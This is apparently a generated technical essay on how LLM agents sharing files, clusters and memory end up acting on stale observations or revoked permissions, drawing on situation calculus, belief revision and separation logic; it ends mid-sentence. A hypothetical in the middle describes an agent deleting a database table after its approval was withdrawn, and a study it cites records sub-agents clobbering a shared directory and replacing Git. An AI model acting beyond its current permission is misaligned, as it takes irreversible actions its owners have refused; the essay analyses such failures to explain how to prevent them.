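# Keeping an AI agent's beliefs and permissions valid when other processes change shared state

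## What goes wrong when other processes change what an agent relies on?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by using software tools. The model requests a tool, such as a command that opens a file, queries a database or restarts a server. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes this design as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". People, ordinary programs and other agents usually work on the same files and servers. They can change something after the agent has read it, or revoke a permission after the agent has received it, and the agent may then keep acting on the outdated information or the revoked permission.

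The model's information about its task is in its context, the text that the software feeds to it at each step: instructions, the model's own earlier output and the results of its tool calls. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the context as append-only, meaning that new text is added at the end and earlier tool results stay unchanged. Because the context normally ends with the session, many agents also have a long-term memory, notes stored outside the context that the agent can load later. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* documents a service in which this memory is a directory of text files that several sessions can attach and write to.

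Shared state is anything that the agent and at least one other process can read or change, such as a file, a database row, a cluster of servers, or a memory directory that several sessions use. An agent's context is private by comparison. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies state by who can write to it, so it counts an agent's inbox as shared, because other agents put messages in it, and the agent's chain of reasoning as private.

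An observation is what a tool returned at one moment, kept in the agent's context or memory. A belief is a statement about the world, observed or inferred, that the agent stores and acts on. A premise is a belief, or a fact outside the agent, that a plan or permission depends on.

### An observation is a snapshot

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) give an example in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*. An agent that maintains an online shop's code reads a configuration file and finds that orders of 100 or more ship free. Something outside the agent's view then lowers the threshold in the file to 50. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent wrongly answers no, because its context still contains the old threshold and nothing marks it as outdated.

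The definition they build on this is short. Before step $t$ the context is

$$C^t = (p, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the prompt, each $a_i$ is an action and each $o_i$ is the observation that came back. If action $a_i$ read a resource $R$, then $o_i = \text{read}_i(R)$, the content of $R$ at step $i$. At a later step $j$,

$$\text{stale}(o_i, j) \iff o_i \in C^j \ \text{ and } \ o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R).$$

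An observation is stale if it is still in the agent's context but differs from what reading the same resource would return now. The agent cannot tell from its context alone whether an observation is stale, because the context does not show what a new read would return. It has to read the resource again or receive a notification that it has changed.

Under this definition, an observation is stale whenever it differs from the current content, whether or not the difference matters. If another agent adds one line to a log that the first agent once scanned, the first agent's observation of the log is stale, though its plan probably didn't depend on the log. And if the shop's threshold drops to 50 and later returns to 100, the old observation stops being stale, even though the agent gave wrong answers in between.

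The definition also covers only what came directly from a resource. "An order of 60 does not ship free" is an inference, and the agent may keep it in a memory note long after the file's contents have dropped out of its context. Beliefs in general need a slightly wider definition, in which a belief is stale if it was correct when the agent stored it but no longer matches the state it describes. This excludes beliefs that were false from the start.

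Ordinary programs also work from snapshots, but language models take longer between reading and acting. Yang and colleagues point out that a tool call takes milliseconds while the model's reasoning takes seconds to minutes, so other processes can change a file several times while an agent is still reasoning about the version it read.

### Two agents and a canary

Lyu and colleagues built a system that notifies agents of conflicting changes, and they measured what happens without it on a live Kubernetes cluster. Kubernetes is software that keeps programs running across a group of machines. A deployment is its record of one program, and it specifies which packaged version (the image) to run and how many copies.

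Agent A had a repair job from AIOpsLab, a collection of server incidents from Microsoft Research. A faulty update had put an unknown number of deployments on the wrong image, and A had to find them all and restore the right image. Agent B was preparing a canary for a service named geo. A canary is a trial copy that takes a small share of real traffic before a full release. B had to read which image geo was running and create a deployment, geo-canary, with the same image and no running copies yet.

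| Time | Event | In A's context | In B's context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The faulty update has put geo on the bad image | | |
| before 4.5 s | A lists the deployments | three to repair: geo, profile, reservation | |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image | the same three | geo has the bad image |
| 6.1 s | B creates geo-canary with that image | the same three, without the canary | geo and geo-canary have the bad image |
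| 8.2 s | A restores the right image on its three deployments | all three repaired | geo has the bad image (now stale) |

Both agents reported success, but the cluster ended up with a canary on an image known to be bad. No copies of the canary were running, so no alarm would sound until it received live traffic during the release window.

Two database terms help explain what went wrong. A change commits when it takes effect and others can see it, which on a live cluster happens as soon as the command runs. An operation is atomic if no other change can happen partway through it. Each command here can be treated as atomic, but A's listing and A's repair were separate commands, and B did all of its work between them.

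Reading again before writing would have helped A but not B. If A had listed again just before the repair, it would have found the canary. B would have seen the same bad image, because geo still had it at 6.1 seconds. Neither agent could tell from its own task whether it needed the second read.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that no stronger model would have acted differently, because every step was correct when it ran. That seems slightly too strong. A's closing check listed the new canary, which A judged to be outside the incident, and a more suspicious agent might have looked at the canary's image. But a design that relies on one agent being suspicious of another's work gives no guarantee, and they are right on their main point that the fault lies in how the steps interleaved.

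### The serial-order test

In database theory, a concurrent run is usually considered correct if it is serializable, meaning that its outcome equals that of running the same agents one after another in some order. Lyu and colleagues, who apply this test to agents working as peers, require that every reading match what the agent would have seen in its place in that order, and that every object end up as that order would have left it.

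If A runs first, it repairs geo, and B then copies the good image to the canary. If B runs first, it copies the bad image to the canary, and A then lists four faulty deployments instead of three and repairs them all. The canary ends on the good image in both cases. In the measured run it ended on the bad one, which could not have happened if A and B had run one after the other.

The readings also fail, though it is easy to misidentify where. Lyu and colleagues point to B's reading of geo's image. That reading is fine on its own, because B would also have seen the bad image if it had gone first. A's list without a canary is also fine on its own if A went first. The readings fail together because they require opposite orders in the same run.

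The test accepts either order, even if the users wanted a particular one. It also assumes that each agent would work correctly alone, so it doesn't catch a clumsy repair by a lone agent.

### Why separate files are not enough

The most common advice for parallel agents is to keep them off each other's files. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a manual for running coding agents as a team, warns that two teammates who edit the same file will overwrite each other and recommends giving each a different set of files. The canary run already followed this rule. A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one, so they never wrote to the same object, but they did read the same state.

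The rule that agents work in separate files does prevent a good deal of damage. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies 804 coordination failures in 1,062 runs where the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code could start their own sub-agents. Problems with shared state and merging made up 267 of these failures, the largest of four groups, and 213 of those were concurrent writes to the same or related files. Separate files are meant to prevent most of those writes.

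The other 54 were changes to the agents' shared environment. In one run, two sub-agents both used the temporary directory /tmp/t1 for test data. After the first had set up its files, the second deleted and recreated the directory, and the first unknowingly continued with the wrong data. In another run, a sub-agent replaced the machine's copy of Git, the standard version-control program, and later commands used the altered copy. A division of the project's source files would probably not have listed either the temporary directory or Git.

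Separate edits can also conflict in the program's logic. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes two programmers' changes to a price service. One adds a cache, a store of recently read prices, and makes the existing update function clear a price's cached entry whenever it changes that price. The other, working from the old code, adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database. Each change is correct alone, and the two merge without a text conflict. But when a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, the service keeps returning the cached price of 100.

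How often this happens depends heavily on the tasks tested. Xia and colleagues built tasks in which a script changed a function that the agent's new code had to call. Agents that could not see the change produced code that failed after merging in 105 of 108 runs. When the researchers instead used 417 pairs of real changes from the history of Django, a widely used web framework, the problem appeared in one of 834 runs. They suspect that review had already made those historical changes compatible, and they warn against treating the high figure as a rate for everyday work. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) used requirements chosen to contradict each other. Parallel agents unaware of one another succeeded 38% of the time even when they had the tests, compared with 98% for a single agent. Both high failure rates come from tasks built to cause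 trouble, and the rate in parallel work before review is still unknown.

Preventing agents from overwriting each other's notes doesn't stop them from relying on outdated ones. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that several agents can work on one memory store at the same time "without overwriting each other". But an agent that loaded a note before another agent changed it still has the old text in its context.

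### When the permission changes instead

Software without a language model can fail in the same way. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure of this type that disrupted part of Amazon's cloud in October 2025. DynamoDB is a database service. Several copies of a program called the DNS Enactor keep its network addresses current by applying plans that another program produces. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. One Enactor passed this check but was then unusually delayed, and a second Enactor applied a much newer plan in the meantime. The first Enactor, relying on its outdated check, then overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The second Enactor's clean-up job deleted the old plan because of its age, which removed every address for the service's regional endpoint. For nearly three hours, customers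 who used that endpoint could not open new connections. Although each address update was atomic, the check and the update were not a single atomic operation, so another Enactor could apply a plan between them.

An agent's permission has the same weakness as the Enactor's check on whether it could go ahead. A permission is the agent's right to carry out a particular action on a particular object, granted by the object's owner or by a policy. Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission.

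In a hypothetical case, an agent tidying a company's database reads a ticket at 9:00 in which the owner of an old orders table approves its deletion. The agent starts by copying out some columns that a report still needs. At 9:20 the owner withdraws the approval because the auditors have asked for the table. At 9:35 the agent finishes copying and deletes the table.

Everything the agent believed about the table was true at 9:35, including its name, its contents and the fact that no program used it any more. Only the approval had changed, so the agent's record of the ticket was stale. Having a stale record is not quite the same failure as acting without permission. If the database had checked the approval at the moment of deletion, it would have rejected the request, and the stale record would have done no harm. If the database checks only whether the agent's login can delete tables, the deletion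 goes through even when the agent has read that the approval was withdrawn.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, treats permissions and credentials as part of that state because a stored credential can give access long after the user meant it to lapse.

The serial-order test does not catch the deleted table. If the owner did nothing at 9:20 except record the withdrawal of approval, the outcome is the same as if the agent had finished all its work before the withdrawal. In both cases, the table is gone and the approval is withdrawn. The run is therefore serializable, but the owner can rightly object that the agent deleted the table without approval. Permission needs a separate requirement that the right to act still exists when the action commits.

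### Wrong belief, outdated plan, lost permission

The shop agent that answered using the old threshold had a wrong belief. Rereading the file would have corrected it, as long as the agent also dropped whatever it had inferred from the old threshold.

An agent can correct a belief without revising the plan or redoing the work that depended on the old one. After its closing check, A knew that geo-canary existed, but its understanding of the job still came from the first listing, which showed three deployments. Similarly, if someone had told B at 8.2 seconds that geo now had the good image, B's belief about geo would have been correct immediately, but geo-canary would have stayed on the bad image until B went back and changed it.

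An agent can lose permission to act even when its beliefs about the object are correct and its plan is sound. The agent in the database had the right table and a sensible sequence of steps, but it could not have learned from inspecting the table that the owner had changed their mind.

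## How can an agent work out what a change leaves true?

An agent that learns of a change has to decide which of its other beliefs are still true. When agent A puts a new image on the deployment geo, agent B should stop believing that geo has the bad image, but it has no reason to doubt what it knows about the other deployments. People make this kind of judgment without noticing, but logicians found it hard to write down, a difficulty they call the frame problem.

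McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, met this problem while trying to prove that one person could phone another by looking up a number and dialling it. They had in mind a program that acts only on plans it can prove will work. Their premises were that the caller has a phone book and a telephone, that the other person is listed and at home, and that dialling the number of someone at home leads to a conversation.

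The proof fails because the premises establish only that the caller has a telephone before the look-up. They don't rule out that looking up a number makes the telephone disappear or sends the other person out of the house. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding that a look-up changes neither fact, and they admitted that this was "quite ad hoc".

### Listing what stays the same

Their notation, the situation calculus, represents the world as a series of situations. $S_0$ is the initial situation, and $do(a,s)$ is the situation after doing action $a$ in situation $s$. A fluent is a property that can differ from one situation to the next, such as a deployment's image. An effect axiom states what an action changes, and a frame axiom states something it leaves unchanged.

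McCarthy and Hayes expected to need about $mn$ statements of what stays the same for $n$ actions and $m$ fluents (properties that can change). Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, puts the worst case at twice that, because for each action a fluent needs one axiom for staying true and another for staying false. A cluster tool with 20 commands and 50 properties could need up to 2,000 axioms. Nearly all of them would be trivial, such as "adding a copy of profile does not change geo's image", and adding one more command could require another 100.

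McCarthy and Hayes suggested describing an action only by the fluents it changes and assuming the rest stay the same, much as an assignment in a program changes one variable and leaves the others alone. Separation logic, a later logic for programs that modify memory, has a similar rule called the frame rule. It lets a proof about one part of memory still hold when unrelated memory is added (O'Connor, Linares Arévalo and Rizkallah, 2023, *Uniqueness is Separation*).

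### Reiter's successor state axiom

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, organised the axioms by fluent instead of by action. Each fluent $F$ gets one successor state axiom, which lists everything that can change it:

$$F(\vec{x}, do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \gamma_F^+(\vec{x},a,s) \lor \big(F(\vec{x},s) \land \lnot \gamma_F^-(\vec{x},a,s)\big)$$

The left side means that $F$ holds of the objects $\vec{x}$ after action $a$. On the right, $\gamma_F^+$ covers all the conditions under which $a$ makes $F$ true, $\gamma_F^-$ covers all those under which $a$ makes it false, and $F(\vec{x},s)$ means that $F$ held before. So $F$ holds after $a$ exactly when either $a$ made it true, or it was already true and $a$ did not make it false.

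Take the image of a deployment. Let $Image(d,i,s)$ mean that deployment $d$ has image $i$ in situation $s$, and suppose that only three commands matter: one creates a deployment with a given image, one sets the image of an existing deployment, and one deletes a deployment. The axiom is then

$$\begin{aligned} Image(d,i,do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow{}& a = create(d,i) \lor a = set(d,i) \\ &\lor \big(Image(d,i,s) \land a \neq delete(d) \land \lnot\exists j\,(a = set(d,j) \land j \neq i)\big). \end{aligned}$$

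Soutchanski uses nearly the same pattern for the colour of an object, which only painting can change.

In the canary run, B read that geo had the bad image and then created geo-canary. We can check whether geo still had the bad image after that command by substituting $a = create(\text{geo-canary}, \text{bad})$, $d = \text{geo}$ and $i = \text{bad}$ into the axiom. The command did not create geo or set its image, so the first two conditions fail. But geo had the bad image before, and the command neither deleted geo nor gave it a different image, so the last condition holds and geo still had the bad image. This conclusion doesn't require a separate axiom that creating a canary leaves the original unchanged.

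Soutchanski counts one successor state axiom for each fluent and one axiom for each action, stating when the action is possible. The cluster tool with 20 commands and 50 properties therefore needs 70 axioms instead of 2,000. This count excludes the statements that different names stand for different actions. The derivation about geo also depends on the unstated assumption that geo and geo-canary are different deployments.

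The saving depends on the assumption that the axiom lists every cause of change, which Soutchanski calls causal completeness. Effect axioms alone imply only that if someone sets the image, the image changes. Reiter added the converse, that if the image changed, one of the listed commands changed it. Every conclusion about what stays the same comes from that converse.

Reiter's full title describes "a simple solution (sometimes)". Soutchanski explains that "sometimes" means when actions happen one at a time, each has a definite outcome, durations don't matter, and someone has already worked out and written down every indirect effect.

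### When another process changes the image

Suppose the cluster also runs a program that restores the previous image of any deployment that keeps crashing, and the person who wrote the axiom did not know about it. The program changes geo's image without using any of the three commands, so the axiom wrongly implies that the image stayed the same. The cached prices that Xia, Wu and Park described failed for the same reason, because the cache did not allow for changes made by the bulk update.

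The canary run went wrong for a different reason. The axiom already lists the command A used to set the image, so a longer list of causes would not have helped. But B's record of events contained only B's own commands, so at 8.2 seconds B would still have concluded from the axiom that geo had the bad image. The reasoning needs both a complete list of the kinds of action that can change a fluent and a complete record of the actions that took place.

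De Giacomo and Levesque call this a "strong completeness assumption" in *Progression and Regression Using Sensors*. In their example, a robot alone in a building can open a door and conclude that it stays open until the robot closes it, but that conclusion is unsafe when other people are in the building. *Monotonic solution of the frame problem*, which extends a related method to simple worlds with several agents, suggests that the ultimate limit may be the lack of a uniform way to decide which agents can affect which fluents.

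An agent based on a language model usually has no axiom to check. Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that such agents plan their actions without an explicit model from their designers of how the task's state changes. An agent that acts on an old tool result still relies on nothing else having changed the object, but nobody has listed what could change it, so a reviewer has no list to check for gaps.

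### Exogenous actions and sensing

An exogenous action is one that somebody other than the agent performs. The obvious way to address the completeness problem is to add such actions to the theory, with the same kind of axioms as the agent's own. Once A's command $set(\text{geo}, \text{good})$ is in the history, the axiom for images gives the right answer, but B still needs a way to find out about the command.

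Scherl and Levesque extended Reiter's method to cover what an agent learns by sensing. In their account, which Kelly and Pearce (2015), in *Asynchronous Knowledge with Hidden Actions in the Situation Calculus*, restate for several agents, an agent does not know exactly which situation it is in. $K(s',s)$ means that in situation $s$ the agent considers $s'$ possible, and the agent knows a statement if it is true in every situation that the agent considers possible. For a single agent, the rule for how knowledge changes is

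$$K(s'', do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \exists s'\,\big(s'' = do(a,s') \land K(s',s) \land Poss(a,s') \land SR(a,s') = SR(a,s)\big).$$

$Poss(a,s')$ means that $a$ is possible in $s'$, and $SR$ is the result that a sensing action returns. Before B reads geo's image, the image is good in some of the situations B considers possible and bad in others. When the reading returns "bad", B drops every situation in which it would have returned something else. The successor state axioms then carry the fact that the image is bad forward through later actions.

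The condition $s'' = do(a,s')$ applies the same action $a$ to every situation the agent considers possible, so the agent always knows which action has just happened, which is not true in a real cluster. Kelly and Pearce object that, with several agents, every agent would have to know about every action as it occurs. Under this condition, B would have known about A's repair immediately, and its belief about geo could never have gone stale.

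Their own version allows any number of hidden actions between two observations. An agent knows a statement only if it is true in every situation that fits what the agent has observed, including situations in which others have acted unseen. At 4.5 seconds, B knows that geo has the bad image. A moment later, if A could have changed the image unseen, B knows only that geo had it at 4.5 seconds. On a busy cluster, an agent therefore knows very little about the present. That seems correct, but an agent that waited for knowledge in this sense would rarely act.

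De Giacomo and Levesque offer something more practical, which is to attach a condition, or guard, to each axiom. For the robot and the door, they write

$$Alone(s) \rightarrow \big(DoorOpen(x,do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow a = open(x) \lor (a \neq close(x) \land DoorOpen(x,s))\big)$$

$$InFrontOf(x,s) \rightarrow \big(DoorOpen(x,s) \leftrightarrow doorSensor(s) = 1\big).$$

The robot can work out the state of the door from its own actions while it is alone, or from its sensor while it is in front of the door. If neither of these guard conditions holds, the axioms imply nothing about the door, whereas Reiter's unguarded axiom would give a definite answer that might be wrong. A security robot can also reason backwards and infer that it was not alone if it closed a door and later finds it open.

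For B, a suitable guard would be that no other process can write to geo. The logic can use this condition but can't enforce it, so either someone has to keep other processes out or B has to read geo's image again.

### Execution monitoring

A robot can also run its program and deal with other agents' actions as they occur. *Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs* (De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski, 1998) formalizes this approach. After every step, a monitor checks whether an exogenous action has occurred. If one has, the monitor works out from the new situation whether the rest of the program can still finish and satisfy its goal. If it can, the program continues unchanged. Otherwise, the monitor looks for the shortest sequence of extra actions that would make this possible again, and the robot carries them out before resuming the program.

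The programmer has to add the goal to the program as a final test. Otherwise, a repaired program could finish without achieving the goal.

In a simulated test of the monitor, a robot stacked lettered blocks to spell "rome" or "paris". No block had a p, so the robot started on "rome". Another agent then piled blocks on one of the m blocks and one of the three o blocks. The monitor did nothing, because enough usable blocks remained. Next the other agent covered the remaining two o blocks, and the monitor added one action, moving an r block back to the table. Later the other agent put a pile of three blocks on the o that the robot was about to use, and the monitor added three moves to clear it.

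This design is useful because the monitor ignores most changes and reacts only to those that would stop the program from reaching its goal. But the result depends on how the programmer states the goal. Suppose B had been running under such a monitor when A repaired geo. If B's goal was that geo-canary should have the same image as geo, the final test would fail, and the monitor would add a command to give the canary the good image. If B had instead copied the image's name into the goal before the repair, the goal would specify the bad image, so the test would pass and the monitor would leave the canary unchanged.

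The recovery method also cannot detect when another agent's action has helped. If the action achieves the goal but the rest of the program can no longer run, the monitor still adds actions to make it run.

De Giacomo and colleagues assume that the robot observes every exogenous action. They concede that an agent normally sees only effects, such as a sandwich missing from the table after the dog has eaten it unseen. They handle this by comparing the sensed values of fluents with the values that the robot's axioms predict, and attributing each difference to an invented action. This still requires accurate sensors, and they agreed when a questioner objected that observations will sometimes be faulty.

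### A mistaken belief or a changed world

How an agent should fit a new fact into its other beliefs depends on why the fact differs from what it believed. Suppose the shop agent believes that free shipping starts at 100 and then learns that the threshold is 50. If the agent misread the file the first time, its earlier answers to customers were wrong and it should correct them. If somebody lowered the threshold at noon, the answers it gave in the morning were right.

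Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) set out what are now called the AGM postulates for revising beliefs in light of new information. The revised beliefs must include the new information. They must also be consistent, unless the new information contradicts itself. If the new information is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all and just adds it.

Katsuno and Mendelzon (1991) argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* that these postulates suit new information about a static world. When the world has changed, an agent needs a different operation, which they call update.

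Their example is a room with a book and a magazine. Let $b$ mean that the book is on the floor and $m$ that the magazine is. The agent believes that exactly one of them is on the floor, so it considers two states of the room possible. Then it receives the sentence $b$.

| State the agent considers possible | It learns that the book was on the floor all along (revision) | A robot has just put the book on the floor (update) |
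|---|---|---|
| book on the floor, magazine not | stays possible | stays as it is |
| magazine on the floor, book not | ruled out | becomes: both on the floor |
| What the agent should now believe | the book is on the floor and the magazine is not | the book is on the floor, and the magazine may or may not be |

In the revision case, $b$ is compatible with the old belief, so the AGM postulates require the agent to add $b$ and keep the rest. The agent can then conclude that the magazine is not on the floor. In the update case, that inference would be a mistake, because "exactly one is on the floor" described the room before the robot acted, and putting the book down does not move the magazine.

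Update therefore works on each possible state separately. If the old beliefs are $\psi$ and the new sentence is $\mu$,

$$Mod(\psi \diamond \mu) = \bigcup_{w \in Mod(\psi)} \min\big(Mod(\mu), \leq_w\big),$$

where $Mod(\psi)$ is the set of states in which $\psi$ is true and $\leq_w$ ranks states by how close they are to $w$. For each state $w$ that the agent considered possible, the operation takes the closest states in which $\mu$ is true, and then it collects them all. Revision instead takes the states in which $\mu$ is true that are closest to the old beliefs as a whole, and this is how it can rule out one of the agent's original possibilities.

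Suppose an agent knows that exactly one of geo and profile on a cluster has the bad image, and then receives the sentence "geo has the bad image". If the sentence comes from inspecting the state the agent already knew about, profile is fine. If it reports that a faulty update has just hit geo, the agent can no longer tell whether profile has the bad image. A memory store that keeps only the sentence loses the information the agent needs to tell these cases apart, such as when the fact became true.

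Logicians still disagree about the right rules for update. *A knowledge-based framework for belief change, part II* (1994) finds that Katsuno and Mendelzon's version rests on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. *Propositional belief base update and minimal change* (Herzig and Rifi, 1999) compares the proposed update operations, argues for dropping two of the postulates and finds only two of the operations satisfactory. The distinction between update and revision has withstood criticism better than any one set of rules for them. Bonanno (2024) describes both operations with a single kind of model, in which the new beliefs are whatever the agent already believed would hold if the new information were true.

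### Revision postulates for a graph memory

Software for language-model agents now uses these postulates. *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes Kumiho, a commercial memory system that stores beliefs as a graph. Kumiho never overwrites a stored belief. It links each new version to the one it supersedes and marks the current version with a movable tag. Other links record which conclusions depend on which beliefs.

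Park proves that changes to this graph satisfy postulates 2 to 6 of the eight AGM postulates for revision, which include the three requirements above. Park also proves that they satisfy Relevance and Core-Retainment, two postulates that stop the memory from discarding beliefs without a reason. These two were designed for belief bases, which are finite lists of stored statements without all their logical consequences. The software satisfied all seven postulates in an automated check of 49 scenarios.

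Postulates 7 and 8, which govern revision by two statements joined with "and", remain open. Park deliberately rejects another AGM postulate, Recovery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Recovery requires that an agent regain all its original beliefs when it removes a belief and then puts it back. Recovery fails for belief bases in general, so its absence is not a weakness specific to Kumiho.

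The more important restriction is that Park's proofs hold only for propositional logic over ground triples, which are statements such as (geo, image, bad) that link two named things and contain no variables. Park chose this simple logic partly to avoid known impossibility results for description logics, which are richer languages for describing classes and relations.

Without variables, the logic cannot express a general rule such as "every canary has the same image as its service" or "no deployment has two images". Each case needs its own rule. For example, (geo, image, bad) and (geo, image, good) are two separate statements that do not contradict each other until someone adds a rule that they cannot both be true. Any guarantee that the memory stays consistent therefore depends on how complete the list of such exclusions is, or on how reliable the process is that decides when one statement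 replaces another.

The proof also concerns revision, while many changes that reach an agent's memory call for update. Park's example is a client who used to prefer warm tones and now prefers cool ones. The client's taste has changed, so the old belief was right when the agent stored it. Keeping the old version in the graph helps by preserving that history. But the postulates that Park proves are the same ones that led to the wrong conclusion about the magazine after the robot moved the book.

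The postulates all apply only after a new statement has arrived. If somebody lowers the shop's threshold and no statement about the change reaches the memory, the memory can keep the old value of 100 and still satisfy every postulate.

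## What if two names refer to the same thing?

The proof that creating geo-canary left geo's image unchanged relied on geo and geo-canary being different deployments. This kind of proof fails when one name is an alias, a second name for the same object, because a command that mentions only one name also changes what an agent will find under the other. Programmers have long had this problem with computer memory, where two variables often hold the same address. The logic they use for it is also relevant to permissions, because it treats knowing what a piece of memory contains and having the right to change it as a single thing.

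### A three-line program

Cecchetti (2025), in *Separation Logic*, a set of lecture notes, gives this example:

```
let x = ref 1 in
let y = x in
x := 2 ; !y
```

The first line creates a memory cell containing 1 and names its address x. The second line gives the same address another name, y. The third line writes 2 to the cell through x and then reads the cell through y (the exclamation mark means "read").

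After the second line, x's cell contains 1 and y's cell contains 1. Both facts would also be true if x and y named two different cells, so they don't determine what the program returns. Here x and y name the same cell, so although the third line writes only to x, reading y afterwards returns 2 rather than 1.

One remedy is to write down which names refer to different cells. A program with 20 names has 190 pairs to consider, and structures made of many cells are harder still. Reynolds (2002) used the example of reversing a linked list, a chain of cells that each hold the address of the next. Purdue University's *Separation Logic* slides (2026) reproduce the passage. The program goes wrong if the part it has reversed shares any cells with the part still to be reversed, so the proof needs a clause to rule that out. It needs further clauses for any other list that the program should leave unchanged.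 As in McCarthy and Hayes's telephone example, most of the proof is about things that don't happen.

### Points-to and the separating conjunction

Separation logic, which Reynolds, O'Hearn and others developed, puts the missing information into a new kind of "and". It describes the store, which is the part of memory the program has allocated, as a map $\sigma$ from addresses to values. The basic statement is $\ell \mapsto v$, read "$\ell$ points to $v$":

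$$\sigma \models \ell \mapsto v \iff dom(\sigma) = \{\ell\} \ \text{ and } \ \sigma(\ell) = v.$$

Here $dom(\sigma)$ is the set of addresses in the store. The statement is true only of a store that consists of the single cell $\ell$, with $v$ in it. This looks too restrictive to be useful, but larger stores can be described by joining such statements with the separating conjunction, written $*$:

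$$\sigma \models P * Q \iff \sigma = \sigma_1 \cup \sigma_2, \quad dom(\sigma_1) \cap dom(\sigma_2) = \emptyset, \quad \sigma_1 \models P, \quad \sigma_2 \models Q$$

for some $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. In words, the store splits into two parts with no address in common, and $P$ is true of one part while $Q$ is true of the other. So $x \mapsto 1 * y \mapsto 1$ means that x and y are different cells and that both contain 1. If x and y are the same cell, the statement is false, because one cell cannot be in both parts. Nobody has to list the 190 pairs, since a chain of 20 such statements already implies that all the cells are different.

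### The frame rule and its side condition

A claim about a program, written $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$, means that if $P$ is true before command $C$ runs, $C$ won't get stuck, and $Q$ will be true if $C$ finishes. A command gets stuck if it tries to use a cell that isn't there. $P$ therefore has to include every existing cell that $C$ uses, so the claim limits the command's footprint, the set of objects it reads or writes.

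The frame rule extends such a claim to a larger store:

$$\frac{\{P\}\;C\;\{Q\}}{\{P * F\}\;C\;\{Q * F\}} \qquad \text{provided } C \text{ assigns to no variable that occurs in } F.$$

$F$ stands for anything true of the rest of the store. If $C$ works correctly with only the cells in $P$, it also works when other cells are present, and it leaves them unchanged.

We can compare Cecchetti's program with a version whose second line is `let y = ref 1`, which creates a new cell. In both versions, the rule for writing gives $\{x \mapsto 1\}\; x := 2\; \{x \mapsto 2\}$. We need to check whether the frame rule can add $y \mapsto 1$ to the precondition and postcondition in each version.

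| | Second line creates a new cell | Second line copies the address |
|---|---|---|
| Before the write | $x \mapsto 1 * y \mapsto 1$ | $x \mapsto 1$, and $y = x$ |
| Can $y \mapsto 1$ serve as the frame? | yes | no, because x's cell is the only one |
| After the write | $x \mapsto 2 * y \mapsto 1$ | $x \mapsto 2$, and $y = x$ |
| Reading y returns | 1 | 2 |

The proof that y still gives 1 works when x and y name two separate cells. If they name the same cell, the proof would need $x \mapsto 1 * x \mapsto 1$, which is false of every store, so it can't be used to draw the wrong conclusion about y. The logic still gives the correct answer, 2, because the equation $y = x$ remains true.

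The side condition matters in languages where a name can change which cell it refers to. Suppose x's cell contains 2, y's cell contains 1, and a command makes y refer to x's cell. No cell's contents have changed, so the frame rule without its side condition would preserve $y \mapsto 1$, even though reading y now returns 2. The side condition rules this out because the command assigns to y and y occurs in the frame. Cecchetti's version of the rule has no such condition because a variable's address never changes in that language.

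### Why the same statement is a belief and a right

The points-to statement $\ell \mapsto v$ works as a belief because it gives the value in cell $\ell$. It also works as a permission, because the rules for reading and writing a cell both require a points-to statement for that cell beforehand, and without one the command can't be proved safe. Cecchetti describes this as ownership: a function whose precondition includes $\ell \mapsto 0$ owns $\ell$ while it runs, and no other part of the program can read or write it.

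An agent that shares an ordinary belief still holds it. If B knows that geo has the bad image and tells a third agent, both know it. Ownership can't be duplicated like this, because $x \mapsto 1$ does not imply $x \mapsto 1 * x \mapsto 1$. When one part of a program passes the assertion $x \mapsto 1$ to another, it gives up both its right to the cell and its grounds for believing what the cell contains.

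Beliefs don't go stale in a separation logic proof because, as long as one part of the program holds $\ell \mapsto v$, no other part has the right to make it false. Reading a file doesn't give an agent the right to stop others from changing it. Even in separation logic, the computer doesn't enforce ownership. The guarantee covers only code that somebody has proved correct, so a program outside the proof can still write to the cell.

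### Half shares

Exclusive ownership is too strict for data that many parties only read. O'Connor and colleagues note a similar problem with simple type systems that allow only one reference to each changeable value. Such a system rejects a function that receives both an array and a reference to one of its elements, even if the function changes neither.

Boyland (2003), in *Checking Interference with Fractional Permissions*, proposed dividing ownership into shares. Any share of a cell allows reading, but only the whole allows writing. Bornat, Calcagno and colleagues (2005) brought the idea into separation logic in *Permission Accounting in Separation Logic*. If $\pi$ is a share greater than 0 and at most 1, then

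$$\ell \mapsto_{\pi_1 + \pi_2} v \iff (\ell \mapsto_{\pi_1} v) * (\ell \mapsto_{\pi_2} v), \qquad \pi_1 + \pi_2 \leq 1.$$

The two sides of the separating conjunction may now overlap in a cell, provided they agree on its value and their shares of it add up to no more than 1.

Take the online shop whose free-shipping threshold dropped from 100 to 50, and let $t$ be the cell with the threshold. A pricing program and a support agent each hold half:

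$$t \mapsto_{1/2} 100 \;*\; t \mapsto_{1/2} 100.$$

Both can read 100. The pricing program cannot write 50, because writing requires $t \mapsto_1 100$. It has to get the support agent's half first, and when the support agent hands that over, it also gives up its grounds for believing that the threshold is 100. The pricing program joins the halves, writes 50 and returns one half:

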